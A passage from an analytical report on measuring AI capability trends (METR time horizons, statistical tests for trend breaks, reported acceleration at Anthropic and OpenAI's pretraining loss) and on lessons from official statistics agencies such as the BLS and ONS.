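A systematic error, in the same direction on every task, doesn't cancel out, so it could change the horizons by the factor of 2.3 given earlier. That factor reflects the typical difference between people, which Barry separately estimated at about 2.2. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Neither this nor the systematic error changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

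ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger programmers were timed on the harder tasks. If they were, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short and recent models' horizons too low, because stronger programmers finish sooner. If the people timed on 12-hour tasks were twice as fast as those timed on four-minute tasks, the doubling time between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 would fall from 4.7 months to 4.1. This 12% change is larger than in any of the variations ErnestScribbler could run. METR says its contractors on software tasks have more experience than those on machine learning or cybersecurity tasks, but this doesn't show whether experience also rises with task length.

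### Barry's correction for noisy times

Barry's correction goes the other way from the one for failed attempts, because the longest recorded times are probably too long. To estimate the effect on horizons, Barry added still more noise. The program multiplied the human times by random factors, refitted the curve to 200 such data sets at each noise level, and measured how much the horizon rose. Barry then extended the relationship backwards to zero noise:

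corrected horizon = measured horizon × e^(−β)

where β is the rise in the natural logarithm of the horizon when the amount of noise doubles. For Claude Opus 4.6, β is about 0.45, which reduces 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. This is a rough figure, since the same amount of added noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%.

After the correction, different success curves gave more similar horizons. Four of them gave between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, so noisy human times may explain much of the disagreement between curves. When Barry also left out the public tasks, the same four curves gave 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes. Together, these two defensible choices moved the estimate to the very bottom of METR's interval.

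Counting failed human attempts would push the horizon back up by 28 to 47%. Applying that rise after a 30% cut leaves a horizon between 10% lower and 3% higher than the published one. The two corrections may overlap, so a proper estimate would need a single analysis that makes both. Until then, METR's 12 hours is a reasonable central figure because two large errors appear to roughly cancel.

### Rival growth curves and the 80% horizon

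In February 2026, Jonas Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's data on models up to GPT-5.2. One was exponential, two grew faster than exponentially and one levelled off. All four predicted passes and failures about equally well, with a Brier score of 0.067. (This is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so 0 is perfect and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.) But their forecasts differed greatly. The levelling curve almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the exponential curve reached a 125-year horizon about 1.7 years later than the faster ones.

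Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that most of the alternatives would probably fit the earlier models badly. Moss then refitted all four curves to the longer series and again found that they fit about equally well, though no single smooth curve fit well around a bend in the data. METR favours an exponential because it fits models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because growth shows no sign of slowing. METR adds that small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings for a curve that levels off. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it also means that data from the early part of a curve can't rule out a ceiling.

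Moss is right that an interval around an exponential forecast is too narrow if it assumes that the exponential is correct. The growth reported in November makes an early levelling-off less likely, but it doesn't separate exponential growth from something faster. An agency should publish the forecast under each plausible curve side by side. (Deciding whether growth has already changed pace requires a separate test.)

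Moss also criticizes the 80% horizon, which can mean two things. It can be the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or a task of that length picked at random. The second is shorter because some tasks are far harder for AI than their length suggests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss put the horizon at 21 minutes for an average task and 48 seconds for a random one, while METR put it at 15 minutes.

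Kwa answered that METR's figure is closer to the random-task meaning, because METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length, including the hard ones. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model whose 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Barry's later results support METR's figure. Smoothing the observed success rates without assuming a formula gives Claude Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, almost the same as the horizon from METR's curve.

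Moss's 48 seconds is therefore probably much too short. Even so, the 80% horizon is a weak basis for a rule. It depends heavily on the choice of curve, and Kwa calls it "kind of an afterthought" in a January note for METR.

### What a good report would contain

The same note observes that many people overstate the precision of METR's measurements. The best protection is to keep a number together with its limits, in a form short enough for officials to copy whole. For Claude Opus 4.6, it could look like this:

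| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | 50% time horizon of 12 hours |
| Interval | 5.3 to 66 hours (95%) |
| The interval includes | The choice of tasks and chance differences between runs |
| The interval omits | Errors in human times, failed human attempts, the choice of success curve and weak elicitation |
| Results of other analyses | 7 hours 11 minutes without public tasks; 7 hours 38 minutes corrected for noisy human times; 5 hours 20 minutes with both changes |
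| Method | Time Horizon 1.1, with the correction of 3 March 2026 |
| Range of the test | No task longer than 30 hours |
| Sentence to quote | "METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled newcomer to the project about 12 hours, but the true figure could be as low as 5 hours or higher than 60." |

The sentence includes the model's name, the kind of work, the success rate and the range in round numbers. An official could use it to argue that the model had probably passed a four-hour threshold, since every estimate in the table is above four hours. The sentence would not support a claim that the model had passed ten hours.

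## How to tell whether a trend has changed

The last few models on a chart may all sit above the trend line by chance, since every estimate has its own error. The line may instead have jumped once and then continued at its old slope, or it may have become steeper, which is a trend break. A series break, in which only the measurement has changed, can also produce a jump or a steeper slope.

The difference between a jump and a steeper slope matters a lot for forecasts. The table compares a single jump of one doubling with a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four. Each entry is the new time horizon divided by the time horizon the old trend would have given.

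| Months after the change | Single jump | Steeper slope |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 2.0 | 5.9 |

The jump brings every later milestone forward by the same seven months, while the steeper slope brings each one forward by more than the last. About nine months after the change, the newest model would be at twice the old trend in either case, so distinguishing the two takes results from several models.

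A statistical test can detect a change in a trend, but it can't rule out that a change in measurement method caused it. Ruling that out requires running the same models under the old and new methods, as METR did in January.

### One line against two

The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* checked whether two lines fit METR's data better than one. A commenter objected that two lines always will, because extra parameters can only improve the fit. The test should be whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain.

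The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, answers this for a break at a known date. Let S₁ be the sum of the squared distances between the data and a single line, and S₂ the same sum for separate lines before and after the date. With n models and two parameters per line,

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] ÷ [S₂ / (n − 4)]

The numerator of F is the improvement per extra parameter, and the denominator is the scatter that remains. If S₁ = 9 and S₂ = 7 for 30 models, then F is 3.7. Without a real break, F would exceed 3.4 only one time in twenty, so this result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

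That calculation is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. Most people notice a bend first and then test for a break there, which amounts to trying every date and keeping the best. If the tests at ten dates were independent, the chance that at least one would pass by luck would be 40%. Neighbouring dates give similar results, so the actual chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

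Donald Andrews worked out a correction in 1993. The analyst calculates F for every candidate date, takes the largest, and compares it with the values that the largest F reaches by chance. In the standard table, this raises the threshold from 3.4 to about 5.9. The table is for data without a time trend, so the exact threshold for a growth chart is different. The example's F of 3.7 no longer passes.

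Analysts usually exclude candidate break dates in the first and last 15% of the data, because a line fitted to two or three models can have almost any slope. In a series of 30 models with ten new ones a year, this excludes roughly the last five months, the period in which a regulator would most want to know about a break.

In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks. Their method finds the best dates for one break, two breaks and so on, then tests whether each additional break improves the fit enough to justify it. This matters if progress sped up in 2024 and again in 2026, since a test that allows only one break might place it somewhere in between. But each extra segment needs enough models to estimate its own trend line, and most AI series are short.

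### How long a real change takes to show up

Suppose ten frontier models come out each year, evenly spaced, and their time horizons scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The old doubling time of seven months is known exactly. It now falls to four months, so the slope rises by

12/4 − 12/7 = 1.29 doublings per year

The formula used earlier for the uncertainty of growth rates, with s = 0.5, gives the standard errors of the new slope.

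| Time since the change | Models | Standard error | Rise in slope, in standard errors | Chance that a 5% test detects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 | 1.58 | 0.8 | 13% |
| 12 months | 10 | 0.55 | 2.3 | 65% |

After six months, the test would miss this large change about seven times in eight. After a year, it would still miss it a third of the time, even though time horizons would by then have grown eightfold instead of 3.3-fold. These figures assume that the analyst knows when the change happened. If the analyst has to search for the date, the threshold for detecting a change rises from about 2 standard errors to about 3, and the rise in slope would typically take 14 months to reach it.

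The calculation allows for a jump at the moment of change. An analyst who assumes instead that the new line starts where the old one ended gets 1.9 standard errors after six months and 5.0 after a year from the same number of models. Most of that extra confidence comes from the assumption, so a report of a trend break should state whether the fitted lines were required to meet.

Better measurement helps more than extra models. Halving the scatter doubles the size of a change in trend, measured in standard errors. Getting the same gain by adding models would take four times as many models.

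Tolerating more false alarms is another way to get an earlier warning. Ho and colleagues tested this by simulating benchmark results in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. Their method fitted two lines, with the break date estimated from the data, and raised an alarm if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set factor. Under moderate noise, it detected the change within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data.

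If progress sped up in one monitoring period out of ten, and the method caught every case, 100 periods would produce 10 true alarms and 34 false ones. Such alarms are useful if the response requires little effort, such as retesting the newest models or asking companies for more data, but they would be a poor reason to halt a training run. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for investigation.

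On real data, the method placed a break in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the preset threshold of 2, so one of the best-known accelerations in AI would not have triggered the alarm.

### The speed-up since 2024

The evidence for that acceleration is fairly strong. Ho and colleagues note that METR's data suggested a similar change at about the same time, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for acceleration more carefully on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and compared how well they predicted later results. This answers the LessWrong commenter's objection, because an extra parameter that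 only fits noise tends to make predictions worse.

The analysts also checked whether frequent releases had made progress look faster than it was. They filled in values for the days between releases, so that periods with many new models didn't get extra weight, and their broad conclusions held.

Epoch AI found that two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on every measure except WeirdML. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't establish the growth rate or show that the change was sudden.

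A single straight line best predicted results on WeirdML. The benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't focused on in recent training. But it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a moderate break in the trend. The three measures on which progress did speed up mainly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence about AI in general than agreement among three unrelated measures would be.

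METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months shows no return to the old, slower pace, though the estimated human times in the new suite make this somewhat uncertain. Some people had expected the faster growth to be temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that reinforcement learning was catching up with the scale of earlier training, and that if the catch-up ended soon, it would have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

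A frontier series can also change slope because a different company has taken the lead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, separates the ECI by developer. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's stayed the same until it doubled in late 2025. The industry frontier followed OpenAI first and then Anthropic. Each company sped up only once, so the frontier is not moving at four times its original rate.

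Totals across companies can mislead in a similar way. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and 8 (annualised) so far in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Even if both companies keep growing at the same rates, the growth rate of their combined revenue will rise as the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total.

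### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the late-2025 change at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

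The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. Including every developer's models gave an estimate of 1.4. METR says this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration is an artefact.

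Much of the dispute is about Claude Mythos Preview, which was far ahead of Anthropic's previous models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a new slope. The new slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change came ten weeks after the early version of Mythos. A jump without a change in slope didn't fit. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double only recently, but accepts that the pattern could be noise.

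Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could argue for a jump at Mythos and no change in slope. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased internal models rule out that reading, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. For a fair comparison, the earlier part of the series has to treat internal models the same way. Otherwise, some of the increase could come from including them only in the recent part.

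It will take time to decide between METR's line and dprkay's. dprkay puts the recent trend at about 29 AECI points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. METR's slope, 1.63 times the earlier rate, would give about 25. After a year, the two forecasts would differ by only 4 points, about the width of the published interval for one model on Epoch AI's public index. Both support the view that Anthropic has sped up, so an official can take that view seriously without choosing between them.

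The cause is less certain than the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether the acceleration is simply the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had in 2024, arriving later at Anthropic. Break tests can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict the same bend in the trend. Internal records of when Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning, and of what AI assistance contributed to each advance, would be much better evidence.

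Forecasters have already put a lot of weight on METR's guess. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combined the doubling with the 80% share to get a speed-up from AI of about 1.7. Taking 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale gives about that figure, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74. By the same rule, a total acceleration of 1.3 would imply a speed-up from AI of 1.2, and a total of 3 would imply 2.4, so the forecasters' input is very uncertain. Even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months before, had given the 1.7 result less than a 4% chance. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and name METR's report as the biggest single reason.

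This uncertainty is harder to handle when the estimate is close to a threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

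Google DeepMind's October report, by contrast, described a steady rate of progress. Both companies could be right, since Anthropic and OpenAI also sped up at different times. But a single company releases few models a year, and in the worked example a large change would go undetected a third of the time even with data from ten models. Google DeepMind could make its finding more useful by publishing the largest acceleration that its data can't rule out.

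### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The newest dispute concerns a different measure, pretraining loss. During pretraining, which comes before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. If it gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its pretraining loss is the average over a large set of text. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that always gives the right token a 25% probability has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Lower values are better for both.

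*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI developers should adopt perplexity as a common measure. It reports OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had kept out of training.

Two days later METR published its analysis. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line that bends once, in February 2026. The logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. With natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling 2% a year to falling 14%.

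The factor of seven is less certain than the change itself, because the earlier slope is so close to zero. If the true earlier slope were 0.04 instead of 0.022, the factor would drop to about four. METR's range is four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend. Fitting the trend also requires estimating at least four quantities, including the date of the bend, from about a dozen models.

Some of the bend could come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts this is an artefact but mentions a possible problem with tokens. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If the figures don't correct for this, they understate progress before 2026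 and make the later fall look more abrupt. But a change made in 2024 can't explain why the loss fell so fast in 2026.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw gives a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research in a few large training runs. By METR's slopes, the loss falls by about 0.19 in total from late 2022 to November 2026, or 0.05 a year, which is less than a third of the recent rate. If gw is right, the bend is a delayed jump spread over several models, and the loss should soon start falling more slowly.

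*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. METR thinks that Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because the loss was already falling steadily. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different texts, so their values are not directly comparable. Anthropic's smoother curve fits gw's account, in which the sharp bend in OpenAI's curve comes from OpenAI's own history.

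### Why the capability indices show no matching break

Neither the ECI nor the MCI, the index that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November, has a trend break at the time of the sudden improvement in pretraining, though one would be expected if better prediction makes models more capable. Three of the METR researchers behind the MCI suggested a reason in a research note on 5 December. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they think models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning. Both indices let models write at length, so a model that uses the extra output better can score higher even if its pretraining loss hardly changes. METR labels its research notes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

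There is good evidence for part of this. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan also says that large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability scores with almost no change in loss. OpenAI's models could therefore have improved in 2024 and 2025 through better use of output, while the loss stayed nearly flat.

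The hypothesis is harder to reconcile with 2026. For the indices to keep rising at the same rate, gains from the use of output must have slowed just as gains from pretraining picked up. That is possible, especially if OpenAI moved staff and computing power from one to the other, but it needs separate evidence. A simpler possibility is that the trend in the indices did change but the change isn't detectable yet. In the worked example, a fall in doubling time from seven months to four would put the measurements only about 1.5 standard errors from the old trend after nine months. The ECI may be less noisy than the example, but the absence of a visible break since February is still weak evidence that there wasn't one.

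The most direct test would be to run OpenAI's 13 models on the same tasks with several fixed limits on output, starting with no written reasoning. If METR's researchers are right, scores without written reasoning should bend upwards in early 2026 along with the loss, and the benefit of extra output should have grown quickly before then and more slowly since. If scores without written reasoning stayed on their old trend through 2026, the hypothesis would probably be wrong. Some of the data already exist. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) finds that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning, and calls on every frontier developer to publish this relationship, as OpenAI has done.

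OpenAI could test for an artefact by remeasuring all 13 models on several larger texts, including some from outside its codebase, and reporting loss per character so that the choice of tokens doesn't matter. Outsiders would need the pretraining compute and start date for each model to test gw's explanation. Results from a few more models would also help distinguish a lasting trend break from a catch-up, which should run out.

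## What official statistics agencies do to keep a series trustworthy

National statistics agencies have long had to work out whether a shift in their figures reflects a real change or a change in how they measure. Unemployment and inflation figures can decide elections and pension payments, so people with a lot at stake regularly dispute them. To keep the figures credible, the agencies follow published codes of practice.

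The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) require agencies to choose their methods on "strictly professional considerations" and allow them to comment publicly when someone misuses a figure. The UN Statistical Commission first adopted the ten principles in 1994. The European Statistics Code of Practice, revised in 2017, goes further by requiring the law to specify the grounds for dismissing the head of a statistics office. Those grounds can't compromise the office's professional independence.

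The UK has the most practical code. The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which checks government statistics, maintains it, and OSR's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) is the third edition. Each of its main rules guards against a particular failure:

| Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Announce releases in a 12-month calendar and publish at 9.30am on a weekday | Holding back a bad figure until after an election |
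| Limit early access and keep a list of who has it | Trading on a figure, or spinning it, before others can see it |
| Explain the methods, data sources and likely biases | Mistakes that outsiders have no way of finding |
| Give notice of changes in method, with a consistent back series where possible | Readers mistaking a series break for a real change |
| Publish revisions promptly, under a policy written in advance | Quiet corrections, or corrections only when they are convenient |
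| Let the chief statistician decide on methods, content and timing | Ministers picking the method that gives the best-looking figure |
| Remove accreditation from statistics that no longer meet the code | A respected label staying on a figure that has stopped deserving it |

Most of these rules work by making the agency commit before anyone knows the result. For example, an agency that fixes a release date months ahead can't time the release according to whether the figure is embarrassing.

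### The parallel survey of 1992–94

The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households a month. By the early 1990s its questions were more than 25 years old. In January 1994 the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau introduced a new questionnaire, which interviewers filled in on laptops. To measure how much the switch would change the figures, they had first tried the new version on a separate sample of 12,000 households for 18 months while the official survey continued unchanged.

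*Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994*, by Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb, gave the first comparison. In 1993, the unemployment rate averaged 0.5 percentage points higher in the parallel survey than in the official one, so it seemed that the new questionnaire would raise the official rate by that much.

That conclusion was mostly wrong, and BLS found out because it swapped the methods. From January to May 1994, the official survey used the new questionnaire and the parallel households got the old one. If the new questions raised measured unemployment, the parallel survey should now have given the lower rate, but its rate stayed higher. Polivka and Miller (1998), in *The CPS after the Redesign*, therefore separated the effect of the new method, M, from the effect of being in the parallel survey, P. The gap between the parallel and official rates is then

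gap before the swap = P + M

gap after the swap = P − M

In the simplest case, half the sum of the gaps gives P and half the difference gives M. Polivka and Miller, who also allowed for sampling error, estimated P at 0.41 points and M at a statistically insignificant 0.079. The two add up to 0.49, so the gap in the first comparison was measured correctly but attributed to the wrong cause. A separate estimate of the effect of the change, based on payroll and unemployment insurance data, was also about 0.08 points.

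Supervisors suggested one reason the parallel survey had a higher rate: its interviewers had fewer households to cover, so they had more time to follow up with people who didn't respond at first. The two samples also had different designs, and people may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment (the Hawthorne effect).

The new method had much larger effects on some of the detailed figures. It raised the measured unemployment rate of men aged 65 and over by 69%, and the share of unemployed people classed as returning to the job market by almost 8 percentage points. BLS did not revise the figures it had already published, but it gave researchers adjustment factors.

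An AI evaluator could easily repeat the original mistake by having its best engineers run a new task suite with fresh scaffolds while the old suite gets routine treatment. Part of the difference in scores would then come from the extra care. To avoid this, two teams could each run both suites, swapping suites halfway through, and the evaluator could use the same arithmetic to separate the suite's effect from the team's.

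### How price indices replace their goods

Price statisticians face a problem much like benchmark saturation, because shops stop selling the goods in the basket. The usual solution is chain-linking, which HM Treasury and UK Statistics Authority's *A Response to the Consultation on the Reform to Retail Prices Index* (2020) explains as applying the new series' growth to the old series' level. Suppose an index rises from 100 to 110 using the old basket. The agency then prices a new basket at the start and end of the next year. If that basket's price rises by 3%, the index rises to 110 × 1.03, or 113.3. The new basket can cost more or less than the old one without affecting the index, because the agency never compares their prices directly.

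When a product improves, statisticians also have to judge how much the improvement is worth. If a £550 laptop replaces a £500 one and they value its improvements at £75, they compare £550 with £575 and record a price fall of about 4%. Capability indices use a similar adjustment, based on an estimate of how much harder a new benchmark is than an old one.

Chain-linking can also add errors at every link. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) compiles the UK's price indices, and ONS (2018) gives an example with two products whose prices change and then return to where they started:

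| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | £10 | £12.50 | £10 |
| Product B | £20 | £10 | £20 |
| Index using the arithmetic mean | 100 | 87.5 | 122.5 |
| Index using the geometric mean | 100 | 79.1 | 100 |

The arithmetic mean of the price ratios is 0.875 in the first step and 1.4 in the second. Multiplying them gives a rise of 22.5%, even though both prices are back where they began. The geometric mean correctly gives no change.

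The choice of average would matter for AI task suites too. The three ratios from METR's January revision (0.65, 1.11 and 1.55) have an arithmetic mean of 1.10 and a geometric mean of 1.04. After five revisions with ratios like these, a series linked by arithmetic means would be 36% higher than one linked by geometric means.

### Why Britain still publishes a price index it has disowned

The UK's Retail Prices Index (RPI) combines many of its prices using the Carli formula, which is the arithmetic mean of price ratios. The newer Consumer Prices Index (CPI) uses the geometric mean, which is never higher for the same ratios. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) surveyed 30 other countries in 2012 and found none using Carli.

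The gap between the RPI and the CPI widened in 2010, when ONS changed how it collected clothing prices. The change made the price ratios more variable, which raises an arithmetic mean relative to a geometric one. According to Leyland's *The Retail Prices Index, Student Loans and the future of household measures*, statisticians considered the change so minor that they didn't test it first. The UK Statistics Authority's *RPI and CPI a tale of two formulae* (2017) shows that, as a result, clothing prices rose by 15% in the CPI and 80% in the RPI between January 2010 and summer 2016, although both indices used the same source data.

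ONS couldn't freely switch formulas because of a promise the government made in 1981, when it began selling bonds with payments linked to the RPI. It told investors that they could demand immediate repayment if the Bank of England judged a change to the index to be fundamental and materially detrimental to them. Every index-linked bond issued until 2002 carried this clause, and a 2007 law also required the Chancellor's consent for any such change. Leyland calls the effect a "one-way ratchet", since ONS could make changes that raised RPI inflation but not ones that lowered it.

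After a consultation in 2012, ONS decided to leave the RPI's formula unchanged for the sake of existing users. The UK Statistics Authority's *Assessment of compliance with the Code of Practice for Official Statistics* (2013) supported that decision but cancelled the index's quality label, partly because freezing the methods broke the code. ONS still had a legal duty to publish the RPI every month, and it later advised people not to use it.

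In 2018, ONS found that RPI inflation was about 1 percentage point above its preferred measure, CPIH, which is the CPI with homeowners' housing costs added. The RPI's formula accounted for about 0.7 points of that gap. If the gap stayed at 1 point from 2013 to 2030, a payment tied to the RPI would end up about 18% higher than one tied to CPIH.

In 2019 the Authority proposed calculating the RPI with the methods and data of CPIH. The Chancellor withheld consent until the last protected bond matures in 2030, so the change is due that February. The proposal met resistance because of the money at stake. *Measures of price inflation* (2021), a post from the Government Actuary's Department, cites an insurers' estimate that the change could have an impact of about £96 billion. The government has ruled out compensating bondholders.

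Leyland thinks that some criticisms of the RPI are misguided and that CPIH is worse at measuring the inflation households experience. Whoever is right about the formula, the RPI stayed in official use after losing its label, because withdrawing a label warns readers but doesn't change the laws and contracts that refer to the index. *The long run difference between RPI and CPI inflation*, from the OBR, the UK's budget forecaster, notes that the RPI still determines most excise duties.

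A law that set a threshold based on METR's 50% time horizon could create the same problem. Companies just below the threshold would benefit from preserving any method that kept them there, and could argue that a better method changed the terms of the law.

### When households stopped answering

The UK's unemployment rate comes from the Labour Force Survey, a voluntary survey of households. Its response rate fell from 39% in 2019 to 13% in 2023, according to City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation*. From October 2023 to February 2024, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended labour market publications based on the survey, and the publications then lost their accredited status.

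A low response rate does more than make the estimate noisy. Before any correction, the error from missing people is

bias = share who don't respond × (rate among respondents − rate among non-respondents)

Suppose the unemployment rate is 4% among people who respond to a survey and 6% among those who don't. The survey would understate unemployment by 1.2 points at a 39% response rate and by 1.7 points at 13%. Contacting three times as many households would reduce the random error but not this bias. Statisticians can reduce the bias by giving more weight to groups that respond less often, as long as the people who respond in each group resemble those who don't.

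ONS raised payments to participants and hired more interviewers. It reports 80,078 responses for January to March 2026, up from about 44,000 at the low point in 2023 and only 5% below the level at the end of 2019. The total includes some answers carried forward for people ONS couldn't reach. But part of the recovery came from selecting a larger sample, and ONS reports that the response rate in Great Britain was still only 25.1%. ONS also warns that the improvements have probably affected the statistics, so a repair can itself cause a series break.

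The long-term solution is a new survey that people answer mainly online, which ONS has been running alongside the old one. OSR's *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026) found in April that ONS had fully met four of OSR's twelve recommendations and partly met the rest. In *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey* (2026), ONS directors McKeown and Lambert say that a July assessment found the new survey was not ready and that November 2027 is the most likely date for the switch. They add that running both surveys affects the quality of each.

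In May 2026, ONS had too few telephone interviewers for the old survey. To estimate the effect, it simulated a similar loss of responses 10,000 times in each of three earlier periods. The employment, unemployment and inactivity rates rarely changed by more than 0.1 percentage points. If some runs fail or a developer cuts off access early, an AI evaluator could do the same by deleting similar results from models it has measured fully and checking how much their scores change.

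### The dismissal of the BLS commissioner

A revisions policy protects a series only if officials can publish an unwelcome revision without losing their jobs. On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. The same day, President Trump ordered the dismissal of its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed, without giving evidence, that the figures were rigged.

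Large revisions are a normal part of the jobs series. BLS publishes a first estimate before many employers have replied, then revises it twice as late answers arrive. Once a year it checks the total against tax records that cover nearly all jobs. Waiting for all the answers would avoid most revisions, but the figures would come too late to be much use.

US law gives the commissioner a four-year term but does not limit the president's reasons for ending it early. The European code would rule out dismissing a commissioner over the content of a statistic.

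The staff seem to have kept following their procedures. Five weeks after the dismissal, under an acting commissioner, BLS reported only 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June's figure to a loss of 13,000. This is good evidence that the dismissal didn't immediately change the numbers. It doesn't show whether future officials will hesitate before publishing a large revision, or whether the public will believe their figures when those figures please the president.

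An official AI series would need at least as much protection, since its revisions can be much larger. In January, METR raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. If a government body had made that revision while ministers were arguing against new AI rules, its director could have faced the same accusation as McEntarfer.

### Which rules would work for AI

AI evaluators could easily copy the release calendar that statistics agencies use. An evaluator could publish every quarter, on a date fixed a year ahead, and list every frontier model released before a cut-off date. Models without a result would stay on the list with a reason, such as "no access" or "tasks too easy". Readers of METR's chart can't tell whether a missing result is significant. If an urgent danger arose, the evaluator could publish between the scheduled dates, under conditions written in advance.

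Rules on early access matter too, because a capability result could move the share price of a developer or its suppliers. Developers often need to see a draft to correct mistakes or protect secrets. The evaluator could publish a list of who saw the results early and what changes they asked for.

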